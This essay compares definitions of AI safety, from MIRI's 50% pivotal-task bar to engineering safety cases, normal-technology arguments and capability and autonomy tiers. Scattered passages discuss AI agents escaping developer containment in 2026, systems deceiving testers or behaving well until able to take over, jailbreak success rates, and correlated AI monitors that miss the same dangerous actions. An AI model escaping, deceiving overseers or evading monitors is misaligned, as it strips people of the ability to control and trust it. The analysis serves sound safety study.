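Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that a powerful AGI would be acceptable if it carried out some "pivotal" task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. A pivotal task is one that stops anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, turned this into a definition in *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (2022, posted as So8res), calling an AGI "safe" when the risk that its deployment will kill over a billion people is 50% or lower.

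This looks absurd to an aviation engineer. Commercial aviation has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, according to Barak. A 50% risk of a disaster that kills a billion people is eight million times higher, and the disaster is far deadlier than a plane crash. Even much lower odds sound alarming outside the field. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety saying something similar about the next generation of aircraft.

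The bar makes sense only in comparison with the alternative. An engineer can ground an unsafe plane, but in 2022 Yudkowsky thought nobody could do the same with AGI, because chips were everywhere and algorithms kept improving. He expected that within two years of one developer becoming able to destroy the world, five more would be able to. Someone who believes this can see a 50% risk as worth taking, because they expect disaster otherwise. The task must be pivotal for the same reason, since an AGI that met the bar but only wrote software would add its own risk without removing anyone else's.

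Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a developer who got the risk down to 50% would have to stop there. Yudkowsky thinks anyone who could bring it down from near certainty could probably get it below 5% with slightly more effort. Soares compares the problem to finding a circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time. Finding one is the hard part, because you can then run it 10,000 times and take the majority answer, which will be right about 98% of the time if the runs are independent.

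Nobody can repeat a deployment that kills everyone, so the comparison can only apply to design. It assumes that knowledge sufficient to reduce the risk to 50% should also be enough to reduce it further, which is a guess about how the engineering would go. It is also unclear what the 50% measures. David Johnston, replying to Soares, asked whether it was Soares's own estimate or that of someone who knew as much as possible about the AGI. If it mostly reflects Soares's ignorance, further study could change the estimate a lot without any change to the AGI.

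People who think there are better alternatives have no reason to accept the bar. Another commenter, aogara, expected governments and companies to stay well ahead of individuals and be able to contain a dangerous AGI after someone built it. By 2025 MIRI itself was calling for a worldwide halt to developing superintelligence, and if a halt is possible, a 50% risk is far too high by MIRI's own standards.

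A later dispute had the same structure. Bostrom compared building AGI to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since everyone now alive will die anyway. Yudkowsky replied with a parable, the "Asteroid of Immortality", which according to *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* meant that Bostrom was reasoning like a cult rather than a surgeon. Yudkowsky had also been willing to accept terrible odds, but only to avoid something worse than ordinary mortality.

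Other people who worry about catastrophe would require far more. Dalrymple and colleagues think AI systems that are as safety-critical as aircraft and nuclear plants should meet standards at least as strict. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to provide evidence that justified high confidence in a system's safety before going ahead. Soares, by contrast, was describing the least bad result in an emergency.

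### Is "safety" too small a word?

Soares also complains that "safety" describes only part of the goal, because a useless system can be safe. Yudkowsky's example is a sponge, which is perfectly safe but does nothing to stop someone else from building a lethal AGI. MIRI points out that developers could in theory make a superintelligence harmless by burying it deep underground with no network connection, but then nobody could use it. Soares wants AI to produce outcomes close to the best possible in the long run. Bensinger, replying to Soares, preferred "existential safety" to plain "safety" but thought it also left out the good that AI should do.

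Several people questioned whether this matters in practice. Aleksi Maunu struggled to think of cases where preventing disaster conflicts with a good future, but suggested permanent surveillance to stop anyone from developing advanced AI. Linch added economic stagnation. Both would prevent disaster but do great harm, so the conflict is real, though uncommon.

ThomasW made the more practical objection that AI researchers rarely take "safety" as a call to build feeble systems, and that "near-optimal outcomes" would be a worse term because all researchers want good outcomes and each would interpret the phrase in their own way. This seems right. A car that is never driven is safe, but carmakers also require cars to drive. Developers can likewise require an AI system to be both safe and useful without making "safety" mean both. Yudkowsky has gone further and called for different names for different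 problems.

### Where the probabilities come from

The case for putting catastrophe first depends on a probability that nobody can measure. The economist Tim Harford mocks making up a number and calling it "P(doom)" in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). Hinton, who has offered such a number, told CNN that anyone who does so is "really just making a wild guess". *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) notes that there is little empirical evidence and recommends other ways of handling the uncertainty. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments have to prioritise and don't worry much about an alien invasion, for example.

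A second invented example shows how reasonable people can reach such different estimates. Suppose extinction requires that people build a superintelligence, that it has the wrong aims, and that nobody can stop it. Someone who gives each step a 90% chance, assuming the earlier steps happen, would put the chance of extinction at 73%. Someone who gives each step 10% would put it at 0.1%, just too low to justify the research project in the earlier example. No experiment on today's systems can directly show which of them is right.

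Some published arguments are weak in more obvious ways. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. A considerable share of the papers linked the danger to AI becoming conscious or acquiring other mental states. In one, AI develops motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality. That criticism doesn't apply to MIRI's argument, which doesn't require consciousness or a survival instinct. The review also left out the books and online essays in which much of the case for extinction risk appears. But it found that few papers considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. This is a serious gap, because whether anyone could stop a dangerous system depends partly on those things.

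MIRI replies that not knowing what a superintelligence would do is no reason to think good and bad outcomes equally likely. A lottery ticket will either win or lose, but that doesn't make the chance of winning 50%. MIRI thinks most goals a superintelligence might have would be fatal for people. This is a good answer to someone who is optimistic only because the future is unknown, but it is less convincing against someone who thinks training works fairly well, because developers don't pick a system's goals at random. The main dispute is over how much control training gives developers over those goals.

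*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that stating probabilities lets people see who makes accurate predictions about AI progress. This works for forecasts about next year's models, but not for forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be alive to score a correct one.

Still, a government that spends nothing on preventing extinction from AI is acting as if the risk were tiny or the research useless, even if it refuses to name a probability. To justify that with the invented numbers above, it would have to be confident that the risk was below 1 in 800, and critics who call all such estimates unreliable can't easily claim that confidence. The same reasoning gives less support to spending on defence against aliens, because no aliens have appeared, while AI agents have already escaped from their developers' containment.

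## The engineering definition: safety as acceptable risk in a particular use

Safety engineers call a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm in the setting where people use it. This definition reflects that they usually work with risks they can estimate, unlike researchers who worry about extinction.

According to *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025), safety engineering began around 1950 in response to the dangers of space flight and some military technology. It has traditionally dealt with harm to people's health, property and the environment. Fearnley and Habli note that international standards for cars and industrial electronics use the same idea of safety, so engineers who put AI into a car already work with it.

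Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Engineers can rarely remove a risk completely, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. No single threshold applies everywhere, and choosing one involves value judgements.

An engineer usually starts from a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm, such as a syringe pump delivering a drug at the wrong rate. The engineer looks for possible causes, such as a sticking valve, and adds protections until the remaining risk is acceptable. The right protections depend on the setting, as McDermid and colleagues illustrate with a humanoid robot. In a care home it has to touch frail people who may move unexpectedly, so engineers would limit its force. In a factory the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, who need a way to disable the robot before they approach it.

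### One triage program in two clinics

Suppose a program uses patients' symptoms to sort cases into urgent and routine, but wrongly marks 2% of urgent patients as routine (all numbers here are invented). If a clinic sends one of these patients home, the patient has a one in ten chance of dying. In a town clinic, few patients are urgent, and a nurse who checks the routine cases catches nine in ten mistakes. A rural clinic sees more emergencies and has nobody to check the routine cases.

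| Each year | Town clinic | Rural clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Urgent patients | 100 | 500 |
| Urgent patients the program marks as routine | 2 | 10 |
| Urgent patients sent home after any check | 0.2 | 10 |
| Expected deaths | 0.02 | 1 |

If both clinics accept at most one death in 20 years, or 0.05 a year, the program is safe enough for the town clinic, but the same program would cause 20 times the acceptable number of deaths at the rural clinic. Hiring a nurse would cut the rural clinic's expected deaths to 0.1 a year, which is still twice the limit. To meet the limit, the clinic would also need a version of the program that missed only 1% of urgent patients.

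People can disagree about where to set the limit. Suppose the rural clinic can't afford a nurse and treats people in order of arrival, and three of them die each year while waiting. Using the program would cut those deaths to one a year. Many patients would want the clinic to use it, even though it fails the standard that the town clinic meets easily.

Testing in the wrong setting can hide a risk. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. That helped in tests on past records, but a doctor who has already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis doesn't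 need the warning.

### Habli's definition of AI safety

Ibrahim Habli of the University of York adapts the engineering definition to AI in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2024), defining AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI".

"Use" includes the people and institutions around a system, such as a hospital that relies on AI because it is short of staff. "Caused" covers indirect effects, as when a doctor follows a program's bad advice. "Freedom" is rarely certain, so engineers have to explain how confident they are and what they have assumed.

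Habli asks to whom a risk is "unacceptable", and given what alternatives. The rural clinic shows why the alternatives matter. Habli also wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to take part in the decision. Soares's proposal to call an AGI safe at a 50% risk of killing a billion people similarly accepts a terrible risk to avoid something worse. But it is much harder to defend once you ask who agreed to the risk.

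Habli's idea of harm is wider than the traditional one and includes discrimination, misinformation, loss of privacy and threats to democratic institutions. Habli still wants to keep the established methods for controlling physical and psychological harm. Engineers usually treat unintended harm as an accident and malicious harm as a security matter. Under that older division, much of what AI researchers call misuse would belong to security.

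Unlike Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, which classifies research projects, Habli's can tell a hospital whether to switch a program on.

### How the concept has stretched

Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" has undergone "concept creep", the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of concepts to do with harm. Haslam gives the example of "bullying", which in the 1970s meant intentional, repeated aggression by children against weaker children. He describes the term spreading horizontally to new kinds of behaviour, such as online abuse and the mistreatment of adults at work, and vertically to milder behaviour, including acts that were unintentional or happened only once.

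According to Fearnley and Habli, the scope of AI safety has expanded horizontally to include systemic injustice, such as biased hiring or lending, and existential risk. It has also expanded vertically to include emotional wellbeing. Engineers already counted trauma and other severe psychological injuries as harms, but researchers now also count the anxiety or dependence that a chatbot may cause, and some have proposed mental-health tests for language models.

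Fearnley and Habli think the technology is largely responsible. The control system of an older nuclear plant followed fixed rules and had little contact with the outside world. A chatbot can adapt its conversation to each of millions of users, so it can do kinds of harm that engineers rarely had to consider before.

Bias and extinction are both late additions to the traditional engineering meaning of safety, so neither the people who want AI safety to include discrimination nor those who want it to focus on extinction can claim to be defending the original meaning. The fear of powerful machines has a different origin. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces it to the early days of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and quotes a warning that the mathematician Norbert Wiener published in 1960.

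Wang finds both traditions in American policy. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was meant to keep risks acceptable in normal use, including the risk of discrimination. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was mainly meant to prevent mass casualties and huge financial losses, so a model could meet either policy's standard without meeting the other's.

Extinction is also arguably not a new kind of harm, since death has always been a central concern of safety engineering and extinction is the death of everyone. Fearnley and Habli answer that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of the ability to create value and meaning. That is true of the broader term, but extinction would fall under the old definition because of the deaths alone. Bias in lending is a clearer example of horizontal creep. But if a triage program missed more heart attacks in women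 than in men, its bias would endanger health and so be a safety problem even on the traditional view.

Fearnley and Habli list two gains from the wider concept. It encourages developers to consider how different risks interact and what they must trade off. It also pushes them to specify which harms they have reduced to an acceptable level, and for whom. The second gain depends on somebody insisting on the details, since a company can call its product "safe" without explaining what it means by the word.

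Fearnley and Habli list drawbacks of widening the concept of safety, including overloading the discipline and making the concept too vague to use. The widening has also helped to divide researchers into factions. Some people who work on safe AI don't want to be associated with the movements concerned about extinction, and some question what the "AI safety" community contributes. Fearnley and Habli don't decide whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

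### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise use more than most engineers do. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

A model asked to write a persuasive email usually has no information showing whether the email is for marketing or for phishing, which means tricking people into revealing passwords or other private information. If developers make it refuse both to avoid helping criminals, they also take away a useful tool. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on defences elsewhere, such as email filters, secure browsers and staff training. They accept that training a model to refuse harmful requests can deter casual attackers.

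*AI as Normal Technology* applies this reasoning to advanced AI. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity as a normal technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. A mediocre program that runs an electricity grid has much more power than a brilliant system that can only draft reports for a person to check. They agree with people who fear superintelligence that greater capability can lead to greater power, and then to loss of control. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could stop a highly capable system from gaining power, so they try to give it the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect capabilities to keep growing,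 but they would concentrate on limiting power.

Engineers already have ways to reduce the risk a program poses. They can give it access only to what it needs for its job, make it default to a harmless state when it malfunctions, and stop it automatically when it crosses a set limit. People can also monitor it without approving its every action.

Narayanan and Kapoor use these ideas to respond to the paperclip maximiser story. They describe a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible. If it stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system that took orders so literally would therefore fail long before anyone trusted it with important decisions.

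This argument holds for a system that misbehaves openly, but it is weaker against MIRI's worry that a system might behave well only until it was strong enough to take over, because success in small tasks would then be misleading. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to help detect deception. Much of the disagreement with MIRI is therefore about whether such checks would work on a system more capable than the people running them.

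In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, rather than when they develop it. The agents that escaped from their developers in summer 2026 are a harder test of this view, because they were running in internal environments. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving an agent tools and a computer to run on is already a form of deployment, even inside a laboratory. That seems reasonable, but it means developers need protections before they release anything. The escapes also show that a capable system can gain access nobody meant to grant, so limiting a system's power may get harder as it becomes more capable.

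Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters more for control, because a system that could talk its operators into giving it more access would weaken any protection that relied on those operators.

Their later work makes the position more conditional. The 2025 guide says that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) calls the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. So even this view, which puts deployment first, depends on an assumption about how capable AI will become.

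The journalist Derek Thompson argued in 2026 that AI's dangers justified extraordinary action by governments. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers can misuse AI even while organisations are slow to adopt it. The danger then depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

Their main remedy is resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, governments could improve screening of orders for synthetic biology products and help schools and hospitals find flaws in their computer systems. These measures would work whether or not an attacker used AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called resilience the most neglected part of the defence against AI risks, and alignment only one part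 of that defence.

### When a system has no fixed setting

The triage calculation depends on who the patients are and what happens to those the program misses. The developer of a general-purpose model knows neither, because customers may use the same model to write essays, plan ships' routes or advise patients. Habli observes that developers often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose. A hospital that adopts the model knows its patients, but it often can't examine the model or its training data well enough to estimate how likely a harmful mistake is.

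Engineers have met a simpler version of this problem when assessing a component without knowing where it will be used, which some standards allow. McDermid and colleagues recall an electric motor for cars. A carmaker might fit one to every wheel, one to each front wheel and another to the rear axle, or use motors only at the back. Analysing all the possible arrangements was more complex than analysing one actual design, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

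McDermid and colleagues call the study of a system in its setting "downstream" safety, and the study of a general-purpose model's abilities and safeguards "upstream" safety. Downstream engineers may aim for no more than one dangerous failure in a million hours, while tests of general-purpose models have found that jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules, succeed tens of percent of the time. McDermid and colleagues add that even such a high rate might be acceptable, depending on the use. A jailbreak that produces a rude poem matters much less than one that produces a recipe for nerve gas.

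An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

A valve sticks by accident, but a person who wants to make a system fail can keep trying until it does, so the failure rate for a single attempt can badly understate the risk.

When a technology has too many uses to list, one response is to describe its users instead. Crawford (2023), in *What does it mean for AI to be “safe”?*, sorts technologies by who can handle them safely. Only trained professionals should run power plants, most adults can drive with a licence, and anyone can use ordinary household goods. Two people who disagree about whether AI is safe can both be right, because one may be thinking of careful experts using it and the other of terrorists.

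Another response is to divide the work. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it. To connect the two, McDermid and colleagues suggest that upstream researchers could identify general ways in which models fail, such as when conditions differ from their training data, and downstream engineers could then work out what each would mean in practice. Before a self-driving car trained in France is used in Germany, for example, engineers might check whether road signs there have the same meanings and sizes, since a smaller sign would give the car less time to react.

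But downstream engineers can't address every risk. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, also from the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends that organisations deploying AI assess the risks of their own uses, not systemic risks. This is sensible for a hospital, which can't be responsible for what a model might do to the world economy. It leaves developers and governments to assess those wider effects, as well as the risk that a model escapes before anyone deploys it.

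### When a failure has never happened

Engineers can estimate the risk of an accident that nobody has seen. Suppose a plant's cooling pump and its backup each fail on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail on the same day about once in a million days, or roughly once in 2,700 years. Engineers use this reasoning in fault tree analysis, where they start with the accident and work out which combinations of smaller failures could cause it.

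The calculation goes wrong if the failures have a common cause. A flood that stops both pumps makes the backup useless, so the plant's safety then depends on its flood defences. McDermid and colleagues see a similar danger when one AI system checks another. Two checks that each miss one in 100 dangerous actions would together miss one in 10,000 if their mistakes were independent. If both checks used the same model, they might miss the same actions, and together could still miss close to one in 100.

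This makes it hard to estimate the risk from a superintelligence. Unlike a cooling system, a neural network doesn't have parts with known failure rates, and McDermid and colleagues know of no underlying safety science for general-purpose models. It would also be a poor assumption that barriers fail independently, because a system trying to escape could look for a way past all of them at once.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that there are no similar past events or precise models for estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. A forecast of nuclear war is different, because it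 depends mostly on events that haven't happened yet.

They therefore want more research and resilience, and resist restrictions based on such risks. Research could help a great deal, though nobody yet knows what to measure to settle the question for AI, as measurement did for the asteroid. Resilience could make extinction less likely, for instance by stopping a pandemic early, but it can't help anyone recover from extinction.

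If nobody can estimate how likely a system is to kill everyone, engineers have no basis for calling the risk acceptable, so they have no basis for calling the system safe. But they also haven't shown that the risk is unacceptably high, so the definition alone doesn't settle whether developers should go ahead. That depends on whether developers have to show that the risk is acceptable or others have to show that it isn't.

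### Safety cases

In many industries, the developer of a system has to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Regulators in several industries use safety cases to decide whether to approve a system. Fearnley and Habli trace the idea to the British nuclear industry of more than 60 years ago.

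For the town clinic, the main claim would be that the triage program will cause no more than 0.05 deaths a year. Supporting claims would be that about 1% of patients are urgent, that the program misses 2% of them, and that the nurse catches nine mistakes in ten. The clinic could support these with its own records, a trial of the program and checks on the nurse's work. Setting out the argument makes it easier to challenge. For example, a regulator might ask what happens during an epidemic, when more patients are urgent and the nurse is overworked.

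In 2024, Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen proposed four kinds of argument for use in safety cases for advanced AI, as McDermid and colleagues report. A developer could argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that existing controls would prevent one, or that the model could cause one but is trustworthy enough not to. The fourth kind, which they call deference, relies on a credible AI adviser's judgment that the model is safe. These arguments don't need a record of past catastrophes. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it had also introduced safety cases.

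McDermid and colleagues doubt some of these arguments. To show that a model cannot do something, developers rely partly on experts trying and failing to make it do so, and it is unclear how strong that evidence can be when nobody fully understands the model. They worry more about deference, because the adviser may share the model's faults. The same problem affects any safety case for a system that might be deceiving its testers, because even if the argument is well organised, the evidence comes from tests that the system could have learned to pass.

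McDermid and colleagues see more promise in a proposal to have a second team write a "risk case" against the developer's safety case, with both going to the regulator. The regulator would still need to be able to judge both cases. McDermid and colleagues warn that maritime agencies, which would be responsible for approving a language model that plans ships' routes, have neither the legal powers nor the capacity to assess the underlying general-purpose model.

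## The tiered definition: a different safety problem at each capability level

Under the engineering definition, the same triage program can be safe in one clinic and unsafe in another. Under the tiered definition, safety also depends on how capable the system is, so people decide what counts as safe and which harms to worry about separately for each level.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued for something close to this in a 2021 post about alignment. Alignment is the problem of getting a system to act as people intend, which is narrower than safety. Shlegeris thought that alignment looks different at different capability levels, and that confusion arises because researchers often have different levels in mind. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, summarised the post in *Alignment Newsletter #165* (2021), writing that researchers may disagree about methods because they are solving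 different versions of the problem.

### Why researchers choose different levels

Shlegeris distinguishes three regimes: systems less capable than people, systems that do all the important tasks about as well as people, and wildly superintelligent systems. Which one a researcher studies depends partly on how they expect AI to develop. If AI passes quickly from human level to far beyond it, people may need alignment methods that work on systems of any ability. If progress is slower, it may be enough to align systems slightly smarter than people and have them do the remaining research.

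The choice also depends on which outcome a researcher fears. Shlegeris was interested in effects on the long-term future and described several ways it could go badly. AI systems might end up controlling the future, as a second intelligent species could. Someone who fears this will study human-level or superintelligent systems. Or people might get little good out of capable systems, for instance because developers could train a system to answer questions persuasively but not honestly. People would waste their time on such a system's advice even if it never seized power. Shlegeris associated this worry with systems at roughly human level.

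Weaker systems could also do lasting damage without seeking influence. For example, public debate could get worse if AI that persuades is easier to build than AI that explains. Shlegeris doubted such problems would change humanity's long-term course, and wasn't sure all of them were alignment problems. The broad definition of AI safety would include them anyway.

Ben Pace replied by paraphrasing a conversation between two researchers. One was trying to teach an AI human values, and the other thought the project was obviously doomed. The first explained that the aim was only to get the basics right in situations people can understand today, such as what counts as murder now. The second accepted this, but objected that over perhaps ten years the world might come to depend on systems nobody understood, so today's situations wouldn't last. Once they were clear about which capability level the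 project addressed, their remaining disagreement was about how long AI would stay at that level.

### Four things that change with capability

Shlegeris lists four properties that differ between levels. Two make alignment easier as systems improve, and two make it harder.

| Property | Weaker systems | Superintelligence | Effect on alignment as capability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | May do harm by misunderstanding what people want | Should understand what people want and know when it is unsure | Easier |
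| Understanding of itself | May not know which inputs would make it misbehave | Could probably say, if people could get an honest answer | Easier |
| Plans people can't follow | May have them, but is too weak to gain power secretly | Could gain power without anyone noticing | Harder |
| Concepts people can't grasp | Probably has them already | May perform much worse if limited to reasoning people understand | Harder |

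Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to reduce deaths in its emergency department. A weak system might mistake a heart attack for indigestion, and a doctor who examined the patient could catch the error. A superintelligence would be very unlikely to make that mistake. But if it actually aimed to reduce *recorded* deaths, it might take a series of steps that each looked harmless to the staff, for reasons they couldn't understand.

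One commenter thought hedge funds had already run into the problem of concepts people can't grasp. The commenter said the most reliably profitable trading signals are the hardest to interpret, because rivals can copy any signal they understand, so a fund that insisted on understandable trades would earn less. Copying is less of a problem in other fields. For example, a hospital loses nothing when another hospital learns how it diagnoses sepsis. Still, any company that could earn more from a system it didn't understand would have a reason to use it.

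Another commenter doubted that self-understanding comes with general ability. The commenter imagined a man in ancient Greece who could question modern civilisation, which would spend a tenth of its income on answering him. Modern civilisation would seem wildly superhuman to him, yet it would still understand itself badly. The commenter also thought Shlegeris had assumed away part of the problem, because a superintelligence that answers questions about human values in the way people want must already be aligned.

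### One problem or several?

John Wentworth replied that the core of the alignment problem is the same at every capability level. If a system could have provided what someone asked for but produced something else, alignment has failed, whether the system is a superintelligence or Google Maps. Capability mainly changes how much damage the failure does.

Wentworth treats safety differently from alignment. Developers can make a system safer without aligning it, for instance by preventing it from doing anything far outside its training, but this usually makes it less capable. Better alignment would let people use a more capable system at the same level of safety. Wentworth's reply therefore counts against tiers for alignment but is compatible with tiers for safety, since the same kind of misunderstanding can be tolerable in Google Maps and intolerable in a system able to disable a power grid.

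Shlegeris called this a reasonable definition of alignment, though not the one everyone uses, and still saw interesting differences between capability levels. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah agreed with Wentworth that the core problem stays the same but added that the solutions can change. One reason is that putting a person at a strategic point, like the nurse who checks the triage program's routine cases, is often enough to make a weak system work. This stops working once the nurse can no longer tell when the program is wrong.

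Shlegeris originally included negative side effects in the post's list of problems that enough competence would solve. Alexander Turner objected that a system may foresee a side effect and not care. For example, a paperclip maximiser could understand that people regard their own extinction as a bad side effect and carry on anyway. Shlegeris agreed and removed the item.

Turner did think that competence would solve unsafe exploration, and the cleaning robot from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* shows why it wouldn't also solve side effects. A more competent robot would stop putting wet mops in electrical sockets, because a short circuit would end its cleaning. It would also know that its quickest route would break a vase, but it would have no reason of its own to avoid that. An experiment that endangered only bystanders would be more like breaking the vase, so competence makes exploration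 safe only where an accident would also interfere with the system's task.

A commenter also objected that even a superintelligence can be incompetent at something that matters. It might become very good at a dangerous activity before it became good at doing that activity safely. As a made-up example, suppose one system's wisdom score is always ten times its power score, and another's is always one tenth of its power score. If both improve without limit, both eventually reach any given level of power and wisdom, but the second is reckless at every stage. The commenter noted that people are far better than chimpanzees at AI safety but may still not be good enough.

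### Levels of AGI

A single capability level can hide this kind of imbalance. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) warn in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* that a system could be dangerous if it became strong in chemical engineering before ethical reasoning. Their proposed framework, developed at Google DeepMind, rates systems on performance (how well they do a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks they can do).

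Morris and colleagues call the lowest level of AI performance "Emerging", where a system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. Above that, they compare systems only with adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of those adults, an "Expert" system the 90th and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo is a Virtuoso system, but a narrow one because it only plays Go.

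To be rated at a given level, a general system must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 ChatGPT could write short essays at the Competent level but was Emerging at most tasks, so Morris and colleagues classed it as "Emerging AGI". They use "AGI" more broadly than most people do, and say that "Competent AGI" best matches many earlier definitions.

"Levels of AGI" links each level of capability to different risks. Below Expert AGI, harm probably comes more from what people do with AI, by accident or on purpose. Expert AGI would make fewer mistakes but could put many people out of work. Many concerns about existential risk are most likely to arise with Virtuoso AGI and superintelligence, because a system that outperforms its operators at a broad range of tasks might deceive them.

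Risk also depends on how people use a system, so Morris and colleagues add levels of autonomy. For each level, they describe the kind of AI that would probably make it practical and some of the risks it would introduce. One level uses no AI at all, which they consider the right choice for some purposes, such as teaching or exams.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Likely with | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|
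| 1. Tool | A person controls the task and automates small parts | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills, disruption of industries |
| 2. Consultant | AI has a substantial role, but only when asked | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| 3. Collaborator | A person and AI work as equals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | Treating AI as human, rapid social change |
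| 4. Expert | AI leads and a person gives feedback | Expert AGI | Mass job losses, widespread listlessness |
| 5. Agent | AI is fully autonomous | Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

A system's capability level limits which of these roles it can fill, but designers can choose one with less autonomy. For example, someone could build an AGI and never let it act alone.

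The table pairs levels with risks too neatly. It lists misalignment only in the last row, yet the agents that escaped in summer 2026 showed signs of it. Either those agents already counted as Virtuoso AGI or misalignment appeared at a lower level than the table shows. The table also omits bias from its examples, although a loan scorer can discriminate at a low level of autonomy. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the risks at each level still need a more complete analysis.

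Other researchers have refined the scale. According to *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel argue that Morris and colleagues treat generality as all or nothing. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead use five grades, from a system that has mastered a single game to one that can do every human cognitive task. With these grades, a safety assessor could distinguish a program that only plays chess from one that has mastered several unrelated fields. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later Google paper, describes the 2023 levels as a first step and adds a taxonomy of the cognitive abilities an AGI would need to match.

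### Autonomy as a design choice

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates autonomy from capability more sharply. It defines an agent's autonomy as how far its developers have designed it to work without the user's involvement. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action can therefore have less autonomy than a weak one that does a simple job unattended.

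To show this, Feng and colleagues imagine one agent with the same model and tools throughout. A user asks it to help them understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since the release of ChatGPT. They describe five ways to design the agent, named after the user's role:

- With the user as operator, the person plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises reports on request.
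- With the user as collaborator, the agent drafts a plan that the person can edit. They divide the work, and the person can take over the agent's share at any time.
- With the user as consultant, the agent leads and asks for advice. The person can pause it and request changes but can't take over.
- With the user as approver, the agent comes back only when it needs something, such as a password or a decision on the report's format.
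- With the user as observer, the agent writes the whole report alone. The person can watch its activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

A developer could therefore respond to a rise in capability by keeping the user more involved. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) describe the drawback of giving the agent more autonomy instead, which is that people must direct or oversee it less.

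Feng and colleagues criticise company safety frameworks that set risk thresholds by whether an agent can finish certain tasks without human help. Suppose one agent can make money by itself, while another needs its user to click "approve" first. The second agent would score as safer on a test of independent work, but the risk is similar if users routinely approve.

One proposal is for an outside body to issue "autonomy certificates" that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate in a given environment. The developer would have to show, in something like a safety case, that the agent stays within that level. Giving the agent a new tool or environment would require a new check.

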